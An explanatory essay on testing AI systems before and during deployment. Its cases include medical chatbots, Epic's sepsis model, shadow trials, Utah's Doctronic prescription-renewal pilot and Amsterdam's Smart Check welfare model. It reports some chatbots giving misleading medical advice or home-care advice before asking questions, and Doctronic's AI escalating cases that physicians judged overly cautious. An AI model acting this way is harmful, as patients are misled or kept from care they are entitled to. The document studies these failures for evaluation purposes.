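A benchmark may also predict poorly because it leaves out the people who will use the system. A separate randomised study, led by the Oxford Internet Institute and published in *Nature Medicine*, measured this effect for medical chatbots. According to Newsmax's *Study* (2026), a Reuters report, the researchers and a group of doctors drew up ten scenarios, from a common cold to life-threatening bleeding on the brain. The researchers first gave the scenarios directly to three models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R. They then recruited 1,298 people in Britain to work out what was wrong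 and what to do, using either a chatbot or their usual resources, such as a search engine or the National Health Service website.

| | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a relevant condition | 94.9% | Less than 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | Less than 44.2% |

The people with chatbots did no better than the control group. A health service that had looked only at the 94.9% figure would have badly misjudged what patients would learn. The gap was much smaller for the course of action, because the models were often wrong about that even when given the full scenario.

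The researchers studied about 30 of the conversations in detail. People often gave incomplete or wrong information, and the chatbots sometimes gave misleading or incorrect answers. Two people described the same kind of brain haemorrhage. The chatbot told the one who reported the "worst headache ever" to go to hospital, and told the one who called the headache "terrible" to lie down in a dark room.

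The participants were acting out invented scenarios, and they might describe their own symptoms differently, as Ethan Goh of Stanford University notes in CNA Lifestyle's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*. The three models are also several generations old. In the same article, OpenAI cites internal data and says its newer models are significantly better at answering health questions.

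The Oxford team plans a similar study in other countries and languages. Two tests of newer models, neither with human users, give some reason to doubt that better models will close the gap by themselves. *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* (Kopka, He and Feufel, 2026) tested 22 ChatGPT models on 45 cases, ten times each. The models had to choose between emergency care, non-emergency care and self-care. The best, o1-mini, was right 74% of the time, and newer models were no better overall.

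*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha et al., 2026) tested three models chosen to approximate ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Each of the four cases opens with a vague message. In one, a patient who suspects food poisoning turns out to have diabetes and to have skipped an insulin injection. In 9 of 12 conversations, the model gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. This never happened when the researchers added a short instruction to ask questions first. Each case ran only once per condition, and early advice is not always unsafe. But a benchmark that began with a complete description of the illness would have missed this problem.

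The benefits office should likewise test its software on what claimants actually submit, not on summaries that caseworkers have tidied up.

### The Epic sepsis model

In sepsis, the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs, and early treatment can save the patient's life. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

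Epic reported an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) of 0.76 to 0.83. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. Random scores would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking would give 1. According to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, this range was a 95% confidence interval from studies at three sites.

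*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospitalizations. The model's area under the curve was 0.63, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. This means that, given 100 pairs of patients, each with one patient who has sepsis and one who doesn't, the model would give the patient with sepsis the higher score in about 63 pairs, compared with 76 to 83 based on Epic's figures.

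AUROC measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, but the number of cases its alerts catch also depends on the alert threshold. NHLBI, the US research institute for heart, lung and blood diseases, reports that the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 hospitalizations with sepsis, or 67%, although it issued alerts for 18% of patients. Alerts sent to a random 18% of patients would have caught about 18% of the cases. The model caught 33%, which was better than chance but not by much. Only 12% of the alerts were correct, so staff would have had to assess about eight patients to find one with sepsis.

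Much of the discrepancy came from how Epic had defined sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explains that Epic had in effect built a model to predict which cases of sepsis clinicians would recognise, and when. His team used a definition closer to that of US health agencies and removed scores where the alert came after a clinician had acted. Singh accepts that Epic's analysis was not wrong on its own terms, but he objects that its definition is not the one that matters to hospitals or patients, which is a problem of construct validity.

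A hospital could have discovered the low score quickly. If the true AUROC is 0.63, a sample of 100 patients with sepsis and about 1,330 without gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.57 to 0.69, well below Epic's range. The Michigan hospital admitted that many patients in less than two weeks. A local test would also have shown how many false alarms its nurses would handle. But the hospital would have needed its own definition of sepsis, because a test that used Epic's definition might have reproduced Epic's result.

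### Shadow trials

A hospital can run such a test as a shadow trial, which medical researchers also call a silent trial. The system processes live cases, but its outputs do not affect decisions. In the benefits office, the software would draft a decision for each new claim while caseworkers, who could not see the drafts, decided the claims as they do now. Reviewers would then judge a sample of the drafts and of the caseworkers' decisions. The office would learn the error rates of the software and the present process on current claims, and how often the software returned no draft.

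The length of the trial depends on the smallest group of claims, those with income from abroad. Only 1,000 of these arrive each year, so the office needs a little over four months to collect the 350 required for the first step of its test, and about six if it has to read another 164. The office also needs a rule for what to do when a draft reveals that a caseworker has wrongly refused someone. Keeping the drafts from caseworkers protects the trial, but the office should still correct a mistake that its reviewers have confirmed.

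*Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a shadow trial in Britain's National Health Service. The AI system analysed chest X-rays, but radiologists and other clinicians could not see its results. Researchers examined the results afterwards and used them to choose the system's settings and prepare its safety documents. Because nobody acted on the results during the trial, it could not delay a patient's care or cause automation bias.

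Hospitals have no common standard for such trials. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* reports that a 2026 review by Tikhomirov and colleagues found that researchers differ widely in what they call a silent trial and how they report one. The review also found no formal guidance on how to run one. A provider's claim that its software passed a shadow trial is therefore hard to interpret unless the provider also states how long the trial ran, which cases it included and what reference judgement it used.

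A shadow trial also can't show how people respond to the system, since they never see its output. *AI as an intervention* suggests using shadow trials to measure an intermediate result that correlates with the final outcome, and considers randomised trials separately. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* describes a trial at 16 Kenyan clinics that randomly assigned clinical officers to work with or without a language model. The benefits office could follow its shadow trial with a seeded-error test and then release the software to a random half of its caseworkers.

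### An independent repeat

People who repeat the test independently should have no stake in the release. They need the office's written rules, but they should use their own reviewers and a fresh sample of claims, because otherwise they would copy any mistakes in the office's verdicts.

Repeated tests of the original Epic model produced results that differed from the vendor's and from one another. The meta-analysis that explained Epic's range pooled results from a total cohort of 922,754 and found an AUROC of 0.65, but results varied so much that this average is a poor guide to any one hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside results ranging from 0.47, worse than chance, to 0.83. A study of nine hospitals, described in University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*,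 found that the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several other conditions.

Outsiders can also confirm a vendor's claims. Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022 and reported AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems and found AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92. The old version scored 0.65 to 0.84 at the same sites.

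Even so, each hospital would need a local test. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan needed an alert threshold of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37. With Emory's threshold, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60%. At thresholds chosen to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients who triggered an alert had sepsis. Michigan's AUROC of 0.82 also excludes the 30% of its sepsis cases that began within the first hour, before the blood count that the model needs was available.

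The AUROC also depends on how results are counted. The range of 0.82 to 0.92 comes from counting one result per hospital stay. When Wong and colleagues instead assessed every prediction by whether sepsis followed within four hours, the AUROC fell to between 0.75 and 0.86.

All four health systems were already using the new version. Its alerts may have prompted staff to order antibiotics and cultures, which were part of the study's definition of sepsis, so the measured accuracy may be too high. Wong and colleagues would ideally have tested both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. A deployer can avoid this problem by running a shadow trial before release.

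### Checklists and empirical tests of oversight

A test of human oversight also needs construct validity. In their paper on compliance tests, Langer and colleagues contrast cheap checklists with costly empirical tests and propose combining them, so that an empirical test could supplement a checklist whose results are not clear enough. They note that small businesses may lack the resources to find out whether they comply. They also note that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and an organisation could defend whatever it had done, in hindsight, as the best possible option.

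Combining the checklist with an empirical test is sensible, but unclear checklist results are a poor basis for deciding when to run the test, because a checklist can be clear and complete even if caseworkers miss most of the wrong drafts. The office should use the checklist to learn what arrangements exist and the empirical test to learn what caseworkers do with them.

| Subject | What a checklist can settle | What needs a seeded-error test |
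|---|---|---|
| Authority | The rules allow caseworkers to overrule a draft | Whether they overrule wrong drafts and leave correct ones alone |
| Stop button | An inspector presses it and the software stops | Nothing |
| Evidence | The payslips appear beside the draft | Whether caseworkers notice that a payslip contradicts it |
| Automation bias | Caseworkers have attended the training | How often they still accept wrong drafts |
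| Time | The staffing plan allows 12 minutes for each draft | Whether caseworkers catch enough errors in 12 minutes |

Handover and fairness between groups of claimants still need their own tests.

The office should complete the checklist first. If the payslips are missing from the screen, it can fix that before paying for a seeded-error test.

The invented office can afford the test. Checking 2,500 drafts at 12 minutes each takes 500 hours, and first establishing which drafts are correct takes up to 1,250 more, at 30 minutes each. The total of up to 1,750 hours is a year's work for 1.4 caseworkers and costs 70,000, while the software saves 600,000 a year.

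An office with a tenth of the claims would save only 60,000 a year, so the full test would cost more than the first year's saving. It could run a smaller test, with 30 seeded errors among 720 correct drafts, for about 21,000. If its caseworkers caught 21 of the 30, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 52% to 83%. At a false override rate of 2%, review prevents more errors than it introduces if the catch rate is above 48%, so this result would be just enough to show a net benefit. Small offices that use the same software could share the cost of preparing the drafts, but each would still have to test its own caseworkers.

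## Two deployment decisions followed from test to verdict

Utah and Amsterdam each tested an AI system on real cases before deciding how much to rely on it. Utah's system renews prescriptions, and in October 2026 physicians were still checking every renewal. Amsterdam's system selected welfare applications for investigation, and the city abandoned it after a pilot in 2023.

### The Utah agreement

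People with chronic conditions may take the same drug for years, but a prescriber has to keep renewing the prescription. Doctronic, which runs a medical chatbot, wanted its AI to take over these renewals. Utah law reserves prescribing for licensed professionals, so the company applied to the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. The office can temporarily suspend a rule for one company if the agency that regulates the field agrees.

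Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the state's licensing division and Doctronic signed the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* in October 2025, despite the word "draft" in its title. The state announced the programme in January 2026 in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, and called it the first in the country to let an AI system legally take part in medical decisions about prescription renewals.

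A renewal works like this:

1. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old prescription label.
2. Doctronic checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network that holds records of dispensed drugs.
3. The AI asks whether the drug is working and about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health.
4. The AI either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician, which the agreement calls escalation.

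The AI may renew only the drugs on an approved list of about 190. It may not start a treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled substance, and patients must see a clinician after a limited number of renewals. The list includes antidepressants, diabetes drugs and blood thinners, and at first it also included flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats.

Doctronic must send the state a monthly report of how many requests the AI accepted and refused, how many of each a physician reviewed, and how often the physician agreed. Reporting agreement separately for acceptances and refusals is good practice, because an unsafe renewal and an unnecessary delay do different kinds of harm. The company must also report complaints and any adverse health outcome "of which Participant becomes aware", so the reports may miss a patient who stops using the service after a bad reaction.

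### What the 250 cases count

Press reports disagree about when physicians may step back. In January, Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reported that they would check the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication, after which the AI would handle that class alone. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that the second stage would involve checking 10% of cases. The signed agreement differs from both. Part 3C of its Schedule B, which contains the company's safety plan, sets out three stages:

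| Stage | Cases | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 patients | Every decision, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 patients | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month, with a quarterly analysis of escalated cases |

So the threshold was originally 250 patients, whatever drug they took, and stage two meant a review of every decision. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the state now counts prescriptions instead, and each group of medications advances separately once the pilot has filled 250 prescriptions in that group. The office must approve every move to stage two. It does not list any change to the review in that stage.

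The new count is a clear improvement. Under the old one, 250 patients spread over 190 drugs would have given the state little more than one case per drug. But a group can still include drugs with very different risks. The agreement's drug list puts aspirin in the same class as apixaban and rivaroxaban, two blood thinners that can cause dangerous bleeding. If the state's groups follow those classes, uneventful aspirin renewals could move apixaban to stage two.

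Part 3C also sets no pass mark for any of its three stage-one indicators: the share of requests that the AI approves, the share of its decisions with which physicians agree, and the share of prescriptions that reach the pharmacy without a technical fault. An AI would complete its 250 patients whether physicians agreed with 99% of its decisions or 80%. Part 3C does not require the 250 decisions to be free of serious errors, and even that result would rule out only serious-error rates above about 1.2%.

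The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says in its general answers about clinical pilots that a tool must ordinarily reach a numeric agreement rate before it moves to lighter monitoring. That is the right policy, but the Doctronic safety plan includes no such number. The plan also sets no deadline for the reviews in stage two, when a patient could already be taking a drug that a physician would have withheld.

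The choice of approval rate as an indicator is odd too. An AI that renewed every prescription would score 100%.

### The first results

In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a physician. The physician who reviewed the recommended renewals agreed with 91% of them and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the rest. Physicians considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

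Neither Fierce Healthcare nor TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the number of cases behind these percentages, although Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. For an imaginary 1,000 requests, the percentages would work out as follows:

| AI's decision | Requests | First physician agreed | First physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renew | 720 | 655 | 65 |
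| Escalate | 280 | 193 | 87 |

The first physician would have agreed with 848 of the 1,000 decisions, or about 85%. The 65 disputed renewals matter most for safety, because in stage two those prescriptions would go to the pharmacy before anyone objected.

The precision of the 91% depends on the number of cases, which is missing. If the 91% came from 100 recommended renewals, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would be about 84% to 96%. With 1,000, it would be about 89% to 93%.

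#### The second physician

The state also reported a more favourable figure: in 97% of the recommended renewals, either the first physician or a second one found the renewal appropriate. The second physician read only the cases in which the first had asked for more information. Among the imaginary 1,000 requests, the second physician would have read 65 cases and agreed with the AI in about 43.

As with the benefits agencies that rechecked only their errors, this procedure could raise but not lower the agreement rate. The 97% figure shows that some of the disagreement was ordinary variation between physicians, but 91% is the better estimate of how often one physician accepts the AI's renewals.

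#### The information the physicians had

Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing, so the reviewers had an employer or client with an interest in the result. They may have been scrupulous, but the percentages alone cannot show that. They also reviewed decisions the AI had already made, which tends to bias reviewers towards agreement.

The physicians used the information the AI had gathered to judge whether a renewal was appropriate. If the AI failed to ask about something, or the patient forgot to mention it, the physician might not know either. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists information that may be in a patient's full medical record but is not in a dispensing record, such as recent blood tests, a pregnancy, a new diagnosis of bipolar disorder in someone who takes antidepressants, and a note that another doctor has stopped the drug.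 Without that note, the physician and the AI can both approve a renewal that is wrong.

The memorandum recommends against requiring access to the full record. Doctronic would instead encourage patients to share their records or accept a free telehealth appointment, and would note why any patients declined. The office mainly argues that ordinary renewals also often happen without a full record. Doctors covering for a colleague approve queues of requests with little individual review, and pharmacists in most states may issue emergency refills from the dispensing history. By one estimate, 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, so a strict requirement could shut out many of the people the service is meant to help.

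This argument from parity is serious, but the results contain no error rate for ordinary renewals, so the state can't yet tell whether Doctronic matches them. By the memorandum's own account, a long medical history is most informative in chronic illness, which is all the pilot covers.

The office's other, weaker argument is that the approved list already leaves out the drugs for which a full record would matter most. But the list includes metformin, a common diabetes drug for which the memorandum describes kidney tests as relevant.

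#### Safety reports and later adjustments

About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* stated that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident to the office. Doctronic had used a published scale of medical risk to rate the cases in which its AI and its clinicians disagreed, and none scored above "minor-to-moderate". An outside team that tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses. The office considered harm to typical users unlikely but said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

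The absence of serious incidents suggests that the AI and its physicians are safe together. It is much weaker evidence that the AI is safe alone, since a physician could stop a bad renewal before it reached the patient. To find out how much the physicians contribute, the state would need to know what share of the AI's errors they catch, but the agreement does not require a test with seeded errors.

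Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals in response to the overly cautious decisions. In the hypothetical 1,000 requests, the tuned system might approve many of the 87 that were escalated unnecessarily, but it might also approve some of the 193 that physicians thought were rightly escalated. Because the tuned AI would be a new version, the state would need new cases to test it.

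The state's AI office called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and said it was not rushing to reduce it, according to TechTarget. In the same article, Michelle Mello of Stanford warned that once an institution has accepted an AI system, the vendor may be able to change it significantly with less scrutiny than the original received.

### The 99.2% match in urgent care

Before the pilot, Doctronic's main evidence was a study of 500 urgent-care consultations by video or telephone. Both of Doctronic's founders co-wrote the study. In its proposal to the state, the company reported that its AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. According to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), the study convinced the founders that the AI could renew prescriptions safely, and it also impressed Utah's Department of Commerce.

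The standard behind the figure is less strict than it sounds. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in only 405 of the 500 cases (81%), while the treatment plans matched in 496. In at least 91 cases, the AI and the clinician named different illnesses and the study still counted their plans as aligned. This can be reasonable, since a viral cold and a mild sinus infection may both call for rest and fluids. But it suggests that the study accepted fairly broad similarities between plans.

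The study is also poor evidence about renewals because the task is different. An urgent-care clinician has to work out what is wrong with someone who has just fallen ill, while a clinician renewing a prescription has to notice what has changed in someone who may feel well, such as a decline in kidney function or a new drug that interacts with the old one. The state's own memorandum warns against treating urgent care and chronic disease management as interchangeable.

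The study could reasonably support starting a pilot with full physician review. It offers little support for ending that review, and the 91% figure from real renewals is more relevant to that decision, despite its faults.

### The licensing board's objection

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked for the programme to be suspended immediately. They wrote that the board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They argued that each refill requires a clinical reassessment, because a patient who keeps renewing a drug without one may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. The board's late discovery is hard to reconcile with the company's promise, in its safety plan, to share the benchmark results with the state medical board.

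The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the heads of the AI office and the licensing division replied that the pilot already met the standard of care because a licensed physician was approving every renewal. They added that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that the AI office could change or cancel the pilot "if safety benchmarks are not met". They also reminded the board that its role was advisory and invited it to examine the agreement rates.

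The reply is a good reason not to suspend stage one, in which a patient gets at least a physician's signature, but it does not address the board's concern about what comes next. The officials wrote that Doctronic must demonstrate "consistent safety" before stage two, but without a number the board could not tell whether it had. The power to cancel the pilot if it misses its benchmarks is also hard to use, because the safety plan gives the benchmarks no values.

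The American College of Physicians (2026) shared the board's concern and in June urged it to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight. In July, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported that a five-member board of AI specialists, none of them doctors, oversaw the programme, and that the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon.

The state did make several changes. It set up a working group with the licensing board and, according to Fierce Healthcare, began an independent review of the results. It removed flecainide and butalbital, an ingredient in some headache medicines, from the approved list. The May memorandum also proposed that patients on three drugs that prevent blood clots answer questions about bleeding before each refill and see a physician after about 90 days. It called for Doctronic to delete a claim in its terms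 of service that it could not be held liable for medical malpractice.

The expected move to automation had not happened by October, when Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report, said a physician still had to approve every renewal the AI proposed. The initial 12-month term ended that month, and any extension needed a new decision by the AI office. The state had therefore neither rejected the system nor found it safe enough for less review.

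The state's later pilots suggest that it learned from the dispute. In October, Nolla Health began using AI to prescribe acne creams and gels. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that Nolla met the licensing board before the state approved the pilot, and that a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. Physicians check prescriptions for the first 100 patients in advance and those for the next 400 afterwards, in weekly reviews, so this plan has the deadline that Doctronic's lacks. A hundred patients is a small sample, but a mistake with an acne cream is likely to do less harm than one with a blood thinner.

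### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In Amsterdam, caseworkers decided which welfare applications to investigate for possible fraud or error, and they could be inconsistent or prejudiced. The city wanted a model that would lead to fewer investigations, make a larger share of them justified, and avoid singling out particular groups. Dutch officials had reason to be careful because, in the childcare benefits scandal, the national tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, and people with a migration background were hit especially hard.

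The city described the model, called Smart Check, in its public register of algorithms. Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, later investigated the project with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, using documents and data from the city. MIT Technology Review published its account as *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025).

Smart Check used 15 characteristics of an applicant, such as assets and earlier benefit claims, to calculate a risk score. If the score was high enough, the model flagged the application and city staff investigated it. The model could not refuse anyone welfare. It added up a separate contribution from each characteristic, so staff could see what had raised a score.

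#### Bias tests before the pilot

The developers left nationality, gender and age out of the model, but in early tests it still wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch ones. Other characteristics can carry much of the same information. A recent immigrant, for instance, is likely to have a shorter record with the city than someone who grew up there.

The city then reweighted the training data, making some past cases count more and others less when the model learned from them. In new tests on past cases, the difference between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants largely disappeared.

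Those tests had a limitation that reweighting could not remove. The model was trained on past investigations, and caseworkers had chosen whom to investigate. If they had looked harder at some groups, they would have found more errors there, and the data would have contained few of the errors made by people they did not suspect.

The Participation Council, which advises the city on behalf of welfare recipients, had a more basic objection to the city treating people who asked for help as suspects. Spreading suspicion more fairly would not have met that objection. The city went ahead with the pilot anyway.

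#### The pilot and the decision to stop

In 2023 the city ran Smart Check for about three months on some 1,600 real applications. According to the journalists, the model flagged more people than the caseworkers' usual method and was no better at finding the applications that deserved investigation. The bias had also returned in a different form, with Smart Check now wrongly flagging Dutch applicants and women more often than others.

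The reversal may be partly due to chance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model flagged 160 of the 1,600 applications and half of those flags were wrong. If equal numbers of women and men had applied, an unbiased model would still have about a 9% chance of splitting its 80 wrongful flags 48 to 32 or more unevenly. A three-month pilot can therefore only roughly estimate bias between groups.

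But the city could reject Smart Check without proving it was biased, because the model was supposed to reduce the number of investigations and make them more accurate, and it had done neither. Later that year the city ended the project, and caseworkers went back to selecting applications without the model.

Stopping was reasonable on this evidence. A tool that leads to more investigations with no gain in accuracy burdens applicants without benefiting them. The drawback is that the city kept using the old method, whose possible unfairness had helped justify the project. The city could still apply its bias tests to the caseworkers' choices, which need checking as much as the model did.

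### How the two tests compare

| | Utah | Amsterdam |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | How often physicians agreed with the AI | Number of investigations, share justified, and wrongful flags by group |
| Reviewers | The company's own physicians | The city's own staff |
| Pass mark | 250 prescriptions per medication group, with no agreement rate in the safety plan | An improvement on the caseworkers' method, without bias against any group |
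| Authority | The state's AI office and licensing division, with advice from the medical board | The city government, with advice from the Participation Council |
| Stopping rule | The state may end the pilot at any time, for any reason | The city ended the project when the pilot missed its aims |

The choice of indicator made the largest difference. Amsterdam measured whether the service improved, so it could discover that the model was no better than the staff it was meant to help. Utah measured how often the AI agreed with physicians, but both could be wrong in the same case. An agreement rate also cannot show whether patients fare better than they would with ordinary renewals. To learn that, Utah would need to compare missed doses, side effects and hospital visits among Doctronic's patients with those among similar patients who renew in the usual way.

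**Neither set of reviewers was independent.** Amsterdam's staff worked for the organisation that had built the model, although an investigation could at least find facts the model did not have, such as undeclared income. Utah's physicians worked from the information the AI had collected. The state could correct this at modest cost by having outside physicians decide a random sample of renewals from the full medical record before they see the AI's recommendation.

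Both pass marks were incomplete. Amsterdam's aims were clear enough for the model to fail, but if its results had been close to the caseworkers', people could have disagreed about how much improvement was enough. Utah's 250 is a sample size and doesn't specify what results the system needs to pass.

Both governments kept the authority to decide and gave the people with the strongest objections an advisory role. That is defensible, since a medical board may protect its profession from competition and a council of welfare recipients cannot speak for every taxpayer. Utah's timing was worse because its board found out about the system after patients had started using it, while Amsterdam's Participation Council could object before the pilot began.

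Utah has the stronger power to stop a deployment, because the state needs no reason. But that power could easily go unused, since no particular result obliges anyone to act. The state could add such an obligation to any new agreement. For example, a medication group would return to full physician review if independent reviewers found one renewal that could have caused serious harm. It would stay there until a new sample met a published agreement rate.
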